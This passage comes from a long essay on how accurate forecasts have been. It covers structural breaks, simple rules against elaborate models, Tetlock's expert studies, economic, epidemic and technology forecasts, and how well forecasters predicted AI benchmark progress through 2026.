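| Last value | 2.00 | 14.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average of the last four values | 1.25 | 13.50 | 8.14 | 1.25 |
| Exponential smoothing, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.33 | 13.58 | 4.40 | 1.38 |
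| Halfway between old average and last value | 1.25 | 13.50 | 4.31 | 4.31 |

Smoothing looks like a good compromise here, but the old average would work better if the shift were smaller, and the last value would work better if large shifts were frequent.

A forecaster who can't say how likely a break is can guard against the worst case instead. *Robust Forecasting* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2020) derives such forecasts for outcomes such as whether an event happens. If the chance of a recession could be anything from 20% to 60%, for example, forecasting 40% minimises her largest possible shortfall from the best forecast, as measured by the Brier score. Choosing a plan that does acceptably in many futures is a related problem, but such a plan can be good even when no good forecast is available.

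### What the record in economics shows

Economists have tried these devices and many others, and few have kept an advantage for long. Barbara Rossi's *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (2021) reviews the evidence. Forecasts of US growth by the Federal Reserve and by a panel of professional forecasters were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, then badly underestimated the recession. The economic indicators that would have helped were different from the ones that work in normal times. Both groups also predicted too little inflation throughout the 1970s and too much for two decades after 1980.

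Recent data do not always give better forecasts, as the stock market shows. Rossi cites Goyal and Welch, who found that most models that had predicted returns well, especially around the oil shocks of the early 1970s, later did worse than the historical average. This fits the one-standard-deviation rule, because returns vary so much from year to year that their average would have to change a lot before replacing the old average improved forecasts.

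Rossi recommends measuring a model's forecast accuracy directly instead of trusting the model because it passes a test for breaks. Breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasts to get worse. For example, if the noise in growth doubles, forecasts become less accurate even though no coefficient has changed. If the effect of interest rates on growth changes while rates barely move, the forecasts lose little accuracy. Rossi also recommends measuring accuracy over short periods, because a long-run average can hide a change. The growth forecaster's average of 2.2 over twenty years described neither her normal years nor the two bad ones.

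A more ambitious response is to build the instability into the model, for example by letting its coefficients drift. Giacomini and Rossi (2015) conclude that this can help, depending on how the modeller does it. That seems right, because the modeller has to guess what form the next change will take.

### A controlled test

Real data rarely show how much a break harms forecasts, because nobody can observe the same series without the break. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) therefore generated artificial panels of 300 monthly series, each 144 months long, and made copies identical up to a chosen month, after which the level shifted by three times the typical standard deviation. The study used three methods to forecast the last 18 months of both versions, and repeated this five times for each break position.

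*Seasonal Naive* repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. *AutoETS* automatically chooses a form of exponential smoothing and fits it to the whole history. *NHITS* is a neural network that, in this test, used only the latest 18 months as input for each forecast. Without a break, the errors relative to Seasonal Naive's errors in the training data were 1.01 for Seasonal Naive, 0.81 for AutoETS and 0.72 for NHITS. The table shows how much a break added.

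| Position of the break | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

Each method failed in a way that follows from how it uses past data. Seasonal Naive uses only the last year of data, so older breaks don't affect it, but after a recent break it keeps copying values from before the shift. AutoETS fits the whole record, so each old break makes it slightly less accurate, but six months of new data were enough for it to adjust almost completely. The network was the most accurate method in calm conditions and was barely affected by old breaks, but with a break six months back, its total error was more than twice that of AutoETS.

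When the break came during the forecast period, all three methods did about equally badly. Having one month of data after the break did not help much.

The test covers only one kind and one size of break in artificial series, and it isn't independent, because Sprangers and colleagues work for the company that develops the software. They also used a small network with little tuning. On real series from a forecasting competition, Seasonal Naive or AutoETS had the lowest error in nine of ten comparisons, but Sprangers and colleagues note that other researchers have reported much larger pretrained networks beating such methods.

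### When simple rules beat elaborate models

Elaborate models have a disadvantage even without a break, because someone has to estimate them. A method's expected squared error has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far off the forecasts are on average because the method leaves something out. Variance is how much the forecasts would change if the method were fitted to another sample from the same process. Adding a variable reduces bias but increases variance, because the estimate of its effect depends partly on which sample was drawn.

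Suppose that a harvest one standard deviation above normal adds $\beta$ points to growth. Leaving harvests out of a forecast adds $\beta^2$ to its mean squared error. Including them adds roughly $\sigma^2/n$, because their effect has to be estimated from $n$ years of data with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. With 20 years of data and noise of 1 point, the forecaster should leave harvests out if their effect is below about 0.22 points, even though she knows it is real. If a structural change makes all but the last five years irrelevant, the threshold rises to about 0.45 points. Instability favours simple rules partly because it leaves less relevant data for estimating complicated ones.

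The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues call the general lesson they draw from such cases ecological rationality. They hold that whether a rule of thumb is rational depends on how well it suits the environment in which people use it. Gigerenzer argues in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* that people rely on their latest experience selectively, in unstable situations where the distant past is a poor guide.

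His group's best-known test concerns influenza. In 2009 Google engineers published Google Flu Trends, a model that estimated the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu. They had searched 50 million queries for ones that tracked past flu and combined 45 variables. In its first test, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with official figures. (Forecasts can correlate perfectly with outcomes and still be far off, as forecasts of 2, 3 and 4 would be for outcomes of 12, 13 and 14.) Then swine flu broke out in the spring and summer of 2009, and the model, which was based on data where flu came in winter, missed it. Google then increased the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015, after two further updates.

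Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's published estimates with a rule that predicts this week's share will equal the latest official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule missed by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google by 0.38. The rule was also closer in most weeks in all ten regions of the country. It adjusted to swine flu within a week or two, and it was unaffected when news reports led healthy people to search for flu.

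These figures somewhat understate the rule's error because they use revised official data. With the data as first released, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google. A simple regression on the same data point, with two estimated parameters, had an average error of 0.24.

Simplicity may therefore not be why the last value predicted flu better than Google did. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried repeating the figure from a year earlier, which is equally simple, and it missed by 0.73 points, nearly twice Google's error. The econometrician Jennifer Castle, in her *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, objects that they confuse simplicity with adaptability. The artificial-data test supports her, since the simplest of its three methods performed badly after a recent break and the best was a fairly sophisticated form of smoothing. The flu result is still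 a strong case for using the last value as a benchmark, a comparison Google's engineers could have made at any time.

Last-value rules have other limits:

- They lag behind anything that is growing. If cases double every week, last week's figure is always half the right answer. In a reply to critics, Katsikopoulos and colleagues proposed a second rule, which assumes that the latest change will repeat itself. It would get three quarters of the way there, but for a quantity that merely varies around a constant average its mean squared error is $6\sigma^2$, three times that of the last value.
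- They need prompt and regular data. The flu rule works because the authorities publish a figure every week and flu changes little from one week to the next. It would be of little use for forecasting next winter's peak.
- They give no information about causes, so a health ministry can't use one to estimate what a vaccination campaign would achieve. Nor can anyone apply one to an event that has never happened, as there is no last value to repeat.

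### Chaos

These methods are all designed for processes that change, but a process can be unpredictable even when its laws are fixed and known. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so any error in measuring the present eventually ruins the forecast.

If the initial error is $e_0$, it doubles every $d$ days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $E$, then the forecast lasts for

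$$T = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{E}{e_0}\right)$$

If errors double every two days, making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by $2\log_2 1000$, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. Better computers and cleverer forecasters don't change this, because the limit comes from the measurements and the growth of errors. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, therefore treats chaos as a limit on any intelligence, including an advanced AI. Its example of a hard case is pinball, where nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns. In an idealised version of the game, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so a thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the prediction by only four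 bounces.

Unpredictability matters less if the forecaster only needs averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but the usual July rainfall is a good guide to the month. AI Impacts notes that beyond the range of useful weather forecasts, historical statistics predict better than a detailed model of the atmosphere. Base rates are the right tool here as long as the climate doesn't change, though in some chaotic systems the averages may also vary unpredictably.

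Critics of the pinball argument also replied that being unable to predict something doesn't mean being unable to control it. Skilled pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that send it back to them, so they score highly without predicting a long series of bounces. AI Impacts itself describes similar tactics. The critics add that the same argument would wrongly imply that people can't achieve much, since they also live among chaotic systems.

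Frequent correction explains much of this. In the weather example, errors double every two days, so a forecast for day 40 is useless. But if someone could measure such a system once a day and push it back on course, the error would grow by only about 40% between corrections and would never build up beyond that. Engineers control the turbulent plasma in fusion reactors in roughly this way, by reacting very fast.

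In 2021, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied the same trade-off by modeling a decision-maker who adapts to a changing environment. They found that short-range predictions can be much more valuable to her than long-range ones if she can adjust her activities over time, even when adjusting is expensive.

Chaos is weak evidence that an advanced AI would be easy to compete with, and AI Impacts doesn't claim otherwise. Many things that people predict badly do not seem to be inherently unpredictable, and an agent that acts quickly can often manage without predicting the rest. However, steering works only if the agent can observe the system in time, has enough influence to move it, and knows which way its actions push. A structural change can reverse the effect of those actions without warning. Steering also can't replace foresight when the first mistake is irreversible.

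## How accurate have forecasts of politics, economies, epidemics and technology been?

Researchers have scored forecasts in all four fields, and found that some experts barely beat guessing while some cost trends held for decades. A score means little unless the reader knows what the forecasters had to predict, how far ahead, and which simple rule they had to beat.

### Political experts against simple rules

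The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). About 280 people whose work involved forecasting made some 28,000 predictions, as Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between, and the experts divided ten points among them. Most questions were about events one to five years ahead.

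The average expert did slightly better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. A 2019 review of *Expert Political Judgment* quotes Tetlock's estimate that even the best human forecasters could predict hardly more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, and it puts the best models at about two and a half times that. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, about 15% of the events that experts had given little or no chance happened.

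Experts were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that knowledge beyond about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper adds little. But some knowledge clearly helps, because Berkeley undergraduates who answered the same kind of questions did far worse than the experts. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that people who cite Tetlock's book to dismiss experts rarely mention the undergraduates' results.

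The experts' style of thinking made more difference. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". The foxes were more accurate, and some of them beat the extrapolation rule. They also changed their minds more when events surprised them, moving 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If the evidence called for a drop from 80% to 30%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 50% and a typical hedgehog at about 70%. Hedgehogs would therefore take much longer to adjust their forecasts after a structural change.

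The economist Bryan Caplan objects that the test was unfair to the experts. Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so random guessing could never produce an absurd forecast, such as economic growth of a million per cent. This is a good reason to give little weight to the comparison with guessing, but it doesn't explain why the experts were less accurate than the extrapolation rule, which was tested on the same questions.

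### Superforecasters and the one-year horizon

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, most about events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteer forecasters run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

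Tetlock and Mellers took the top 2% of their forecasters, 60 people, and randomly assigned them to five teams of twelve. Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* reports that these "superforecasters" again scored far above average in the tournament's second year. If they had merely been lucky at first, most of them would have fallen back towards the average. (They were also working in teams of other good forecasters by then, which probably helped.)

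In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters predicted events 400 days ahead about as accurately as ordinary participants predicted events 80 days ahead. The tournament did not test forecasts much further ahead than 400 days. He said that on his earlier five-year questions, hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance, and those who did still failed to beat simple extrapolation.

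It is less clear how much more accurate superforecasters are than professional experts. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, from the US think tank IFP, recommends that governments use generalist forecasters but acknowledges that they may be only somewhat more accurate than experts.

Statistical models, which won Tetlock's first test, are also harder to use on questions like the tournament's. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains that the data are hard to quantify and that it is often unclear which past cases are comparable. Deadly incidents in the South China Sea, for example, lack the long data series that make it easy to fit a model to growth figures.

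### Bombs and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few experts to look much further ahead. In 1988 and 1997 they estimated the chances that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes in national borders, including successful secessions. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

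The sample was small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, eleven were proliferation specialists and nine had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. They spent about a minute on each country and could give probabilities only in steps of 10%.

The table shows their average Brier scores (lower is better) and those of two simple rules. One rule is to predict that nothing will change. The other is to give every country the base rate that later turned out to be correct, which nobody could have known in advance.

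| Topic and horizon | Specialists | Others | Base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

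Specialists were better than non-specialists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 9% to those that did not. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists were no better at forecasting border changes. They gave a probability of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, while non-specialists gave 41%.

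Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the science behind nuclear proliferation is firmer than the science behind secession. A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to master known engineering steps, and specialists know what to look for. Nobody has comparably firm principles for predicting which regions will break away.

By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, borders that changed were 23% of the cases at 25 years but produced about 70% of the specialists' total squared error. This clustering does not by itself show that the specialists failed to see change coming, because errors on any rare event are concentrated in the cases where it happens, even if the process behind it is completely stable. Suppose a forecaster knows that 23% of borders will change but has no idea which, and gives each one a 23% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, yet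 77% of her squared error comes from the borders that change.

The proliferation specialists didn't show this pattern. Only about 30% of their error at 25 years came from countries that went nuclear. For someone who couldn't tell the countries apart, that share would have been 88%.

A large forecast error when something changes is weak evidence of a structural change, and the errors that follow are stronger evidence. Economic forecasts are better for studying these later errors, because new figures arrive every month or quarter.

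### Recessions and their aftermath

The economist Prakash Loungani compared growth forecasts with actual growth in many countries and wrote in 2001 that "the record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished." He and his co-authors later extended the comparison to the Great Recession and found little improvement.

Part of this failure comes from how economists publish forecasts. They usually announce a single number, roughly an average over the possibilities. Suppose growth is 2.5% in a normal year and −1% in a recession. A forecaster who thinks a recession has a 40% chance will announce growth of 1.1%, and her forecast will fall below zero only if she thinks the chance is above 71%. Forecasters may therefore have thought some of the recessions they seem to have missed were quite likely. Published probabilities of recession would be a fairer test.

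This excuse doesn't cover forecasts that stay wrong once a recession has begun. The Bank of England's main model forecast so badly during the financial crisis that the bank replaced it with COMPASS, another DSGE model. Fawcett and colleagues tested what COMPASS would have forecast during the Great Recession, and its forecasts also went in the wrong direction. COMPASS had also failed to fit data that were available before the bank developed it.

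The errors of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official budget forecaster, lasted longer still. Twice a year it forecast how fast productivity, or output per hour worked, would grow over the next five years. Productivity almost stopped growing after the 2008 financial crisis, but the OBR kept forecasting a return to the pre-crisis growth rate. In Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Castle and Hendry compare these forecasts with ones from a method that re-estimates the trend from very recent data. The typical error was 3.63 index points for the OBR's forecasts and 1.21 for the method's. The method used only data available at the time, but Castle and Hendry applied it afterwards, when they knew the trend had shifted.

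The pandemic caused forecast errors in both directions within a few months. Castle and Hendry fitted a simple model to British data up to December 2019 and used it to forecast 2020. The fall in output was far larger than the width of the model's 95% range. The unemployment forecasts were much too low, as one would expect from a model that included no information about the pandemic.

A better-informed model then erred in the opposite direction. It included the past relation between large falls in output and large job losses, so it predicted a big jump in unemployment from spring 2020. But the government had begun to pay the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, and unemployment rose much less than predicted. Lucas had worried about this kind of break. Once Castle and Hendry could estimate the scheme's effect and add it to the model, the forecasts became accurate again. They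 also used the gap between the forecasts with and without the scheme to estimate how many jobs it had saved. That estimate assumes that the old relation would have held in a lockdown without the scheme, which nobody can check.

Forecasters soon made another large error, this time on inflation. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast 3.4% for the end of 2022, and in December the European Central Bank forecast 3.2%. Castle and Hendry put the actual figure at 9.2% in both cases. Energy prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, which forecasters could hardly have allowed for the year before. Castle and Hendry blame forecasters for forecasts that are still poor after a shift has become visible, but not for missing a shock like this one. By that standard the OBR's record is worse than the central banks', though its yearly errors were much smaller.

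### Epidemics between the turning points

Epidemic forecasters look only weeks ahead, so they soon learn whether they were right. During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of cases and deaths from many research teams each week and published a combined forecast. The combined forecast did well on average and was more dependable than most of the models that went into it. But the models did badly at turning points, when a wave was starting or about to peak.

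Missing a turning point can make a forecast badly wrong within weeks. Suppose cases have been growing by 30% a week and, from today, will fall by 20% a week. A forecaster who assumes the growth will continue expects 2.9 times today's cases in four weeks. The true figure will be 0.4 times today's, so her forecast is about seven times too high. After a week she has seen the first fall, and if she assumes it will continue, her forecasts will be right until the next turn. Castle and Hendry similarly argue that in 2020, people who kept updating their models could still make accurate short-term forecasts, even though cases and deaths were changing very fast.

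Averaging epidemic models helps little at a peak, because most of them predict continued growth and so their forecasts are too high. A good average score can hide these errors, since in most weeks an epidemic isn't changing direction, but hospitals need forecasts most when it is.

Some turning points happen without any structural change. In the simplest epidemic models, infections rise, peak and fall under fixed rules because fewer people are left to infect. A forecaster who knew those rules and the number of people still at risk could predict the peak. But many COVID-19 waves turned because a new variant spread more easily, a government closed schools or frightened people stayed at home. Each of these changed the rate of transmission, and nobody could predict the change from earlier case counts. It's hard to tell from the forecast errors alone how many came from such changes and how many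 came from extrapolating a trend that would have turned anyway.

### Technologies that stay on trend

The cost of a technology often falls by a fairly steady percentage each year. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested how well this trend predicts future costs. For each year in the historical cost records of many technologies, they forecast later costs using only the data up to that year, then compared the forecast errors with those their theory predicted.

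Their model is a random walk with drift, which is like the running total of coin tosses except that it also moves a fixed amount each step. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, then

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, one starts from today's cost and continues the average change of the last $m$ years. If the noise is independent from year to year, the expected squared error is

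$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term is the noise that will build up over $\tau$ years. The second term comes from estimating $\mu$ with only $m$ years of data. A small error in the estimated yearly rate is repeated every year, so this term grows with the square of the horizon.

Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by 10% a year over 15 years, with yearly noise of roughly 15% (0.15 in the logarithm). In five years its cost should be about 59% of today's, with a one-standard-deviation range from 40% to 87%. In twenty years it should be 12% of today's, with a range from 4% to 34%. The upper end of the twenty-year range is eight times the lower end, but even at the upper end the cost would have fallen by two thirds, so the forecast could still be useful to a buyer planning a power grid.

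Farmer and Lafond found that the errors grew with the horizon roughly as the theory predicted, once they allowed for some correlation in the noise. This is good evidence that some trends last for decades and that forecasters can know in advance how large an error to expect. However, researchers only have long cost records for technologies that someone kept making and measuring, so technologies that stalled early are less likely to be included.

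Expert forecasts have often been less accurate than simply assuming the trend would continue. For years the International Energy Agency projected that annual solar installations would level off or grow slowly, but they kept growing quickly. The agency says that its main projections show what would follow from existing government policies and that it never offered them as forecasts, but many readers used them that way. A forecast that extended the trends in cost and installations would have been much more accurate.

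The OBR made the opposite mistake by expecting an old trend to resume after it had ended. Together, the two cases don't show whether experts generally trust trends too much or too little. Business and economic series are more like the OBR's case. In the forecasting competitions that Makridakis and Taleb review, methods that let a recent trend fade out were considerably more accurate than methods that continued it at full strength. The more accurate methods did not predict turning points. The best one had an average error of 13.6%, compared with 17.9% for repeating the latest value. Almost half of that improvement came from allowing for the seasons, and most of the rest from letting the trend fade.

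Other long-range forecasts of technology are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists some from the 1970s and 1980s. One put the future average fuel efficiency of American cars at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which could mean all cars on the road or only new ones. A 1980 forecast of world population is easier to score. It gave 6.35 billion for 2000, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Population changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

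### Do good scores tell us anything about upheavals?

Gardner and Tetlock note in their essay that *The Economist*'s issue of forecasts for 2011 contained no hint of the Arab revolutions, the earthquake and tsunami in Japan, or the killing of Osama bin Laden. They knew of no other forecaster who had predicted any of these events.

This didn't lower anyone's score much, because hardly anyone had asked about it. A tournament can only score questions that someone thought of beforehand and that will have a clear answer by a deadline. Such questions usually resolve as "no change". In the 25-year study, predicting no change was right in 77% of the border cases even at the longest horizon, and in 98% of the nuclear cases at five years. The IARPA organisers made their test harder by avoiding questions with near-certain answers. But if they only included events that could reasonably be given at least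 a 10% chance, they also left out most upheavals, since a reasonable forecast of a revolution in a particular country that year would have been much lower.

A decade without nuclear war can be weak evidence about whose forecasts were better. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other participants gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But the specialists' figure implied a 95% chance of that outcome and the others' figure implied 87%, so by Bayes' rule it should raise the odds in favour of the specialists' figure by only 9%. Had there been a nuclear war, the specialists would have scored worse than the others. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a sudden disaster will discredit top forecasters whenever they had thought it less likely than everyone else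 did.

They also accept most of the criticism about selection. They chose slow-moving subjects to see whether anyone could forecast 25 years ahead under favourable conditions. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, attributes the good results to easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

But they reply that the proliferation specialists did not win on easy cases alone. The specialists still beat the others both when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the countries that did go nuclear and when they added Iran, and then Iraq, Syria and Libya. Another reply is that a sceptic who gives a good record no weight must be certain that some abrupt change has made the past useless, and nobody can justify that certainty.

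For future studies, they propose that sceptics and forecasters take turns choosing questions and say beforehand what result would change their minds. They imagine a sceptic who expects expertise to make no difference to forecasts beyond five years, give or take 0.1 on a standard scale of effect size. The proliferation specialists' advantage was 0.4, four standard deviations above what she expected. For an optimist who expected 0.2, give or take 0.15, the same result would be only about 1.3 standard deviations above expectation.

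They would also score forecasts of disasters with a logarithmic rule, which gives a forecaster who assigned probability $p$ to an event that happens a penalty of $-\ln p$. The penalty is 2.3 for someone who said 10% and 4.6 for someone who said 1%. Their Brier scores would be 0.81 and 0.98, a much smaller relative difference. The logarithmic rule therefore gives forecasters a reason to take small chances seriously, although it can't distinguish better forecasters from worse ones until there has been a disaster or many near-misses.

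The replies show that long-range forecasting is possible. They are weaker evidence that a forecaster with an excellent record would give fair odds on a revolution or a new kind of war, because her record comes from other questions. The proliferation specialists' advantage didn't carry over even to a neighbouring subject, as nobody found a comparable advantage in forecasts about borders.

### The pattern across the four fields

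How far ahead forecasts stayed accurate varied by subject. Specialists could pick out future nuclear powers 25 years ahead, while an epidemic forecast could be useless after four weeks. Forecasters did well when what they were predicting changed slowly, like nuclear status, or at a steady rate, like the cost of many technologies. They also did well over periods too short for much to happen, as with superforecasters within a year and epidemic models in the middle of a wave.

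The largest errors clustered around changes. Some of these were changes in the underlying process, but others were rare events that a sound forecaster will usually miss, or bends in a curve that a better model might have predicted. The British productivity forecasts are the clearest case of structural change, because their errors kept the same sign for years. When a shock arrived without warning, experts, elaborate models and simple rules all tended to miss it. They differed more in how soon they recovered, and foxes, frequently updated epidemic models and trends re-estimated from recent data tended to recover sooner.

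## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Before about 2021, most forecasts of AI were too vague or too distant to score. Researchers have since asked experts and superforecasters precise questions and checked their answers. Most of these forecasters underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on tests. Other people have been too optimistic, especially about how soon AI would match humans at everything and replace workers.

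### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the forecasters expected it roughly 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction, and the experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Neither group had a base rate to work from, because nobody had ever built such a machine, or an agreed measure of progress to extrapolate.

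In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best scores that AI models would reach on benchmarks, or standard tests, by the end of June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13%, and the actual score was 50%. They also underestimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, expecting 57% when the best model reached 68%. But they overestimated scores on a test of how well image classifiers handle images altered to fool them.

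### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, started a larger test just as the MATH result came in. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

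The table shows the chances participants had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
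| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raised the scores on all four of these questions, so anyone who underestimated the models was likely to be wrong on all four. That makes the results closer to one large surprise than to four. Treating the questions as independent would therefore overstate how surprising the combined result was, giving it a chance of about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts'.

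In the same tournament, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own field.

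The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend, though the institute notes that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

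The institute also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how much risk they saw from AI or other threats by 2100.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked what the best model would score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

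The result is weak evidence that four years of expected progress happened in a few weeks, because the hard section had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so they were wrong by about three problems. Earlier models had already solved three between them, although none had solved more than one.

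In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

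These forecasts are very close to what METR's older trend would have given. In 2025, METR found that the 50% time horizon doubled every 207 days. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in late April would grow to 3.5 hours by the end of December. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months, which would give about 6 hours.

Early news about such forecasts overrepresents those that were too low, because a forecast of the year's best score can be proved too low partway through the year but not too high until the year ends. The tournament's four AI questions are better evidence because the institute scored them along with the other questions that had come due.

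### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already expected AI to advance quickly have predicted benchmark results more accurately. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about AI progress that year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results.

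| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
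| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

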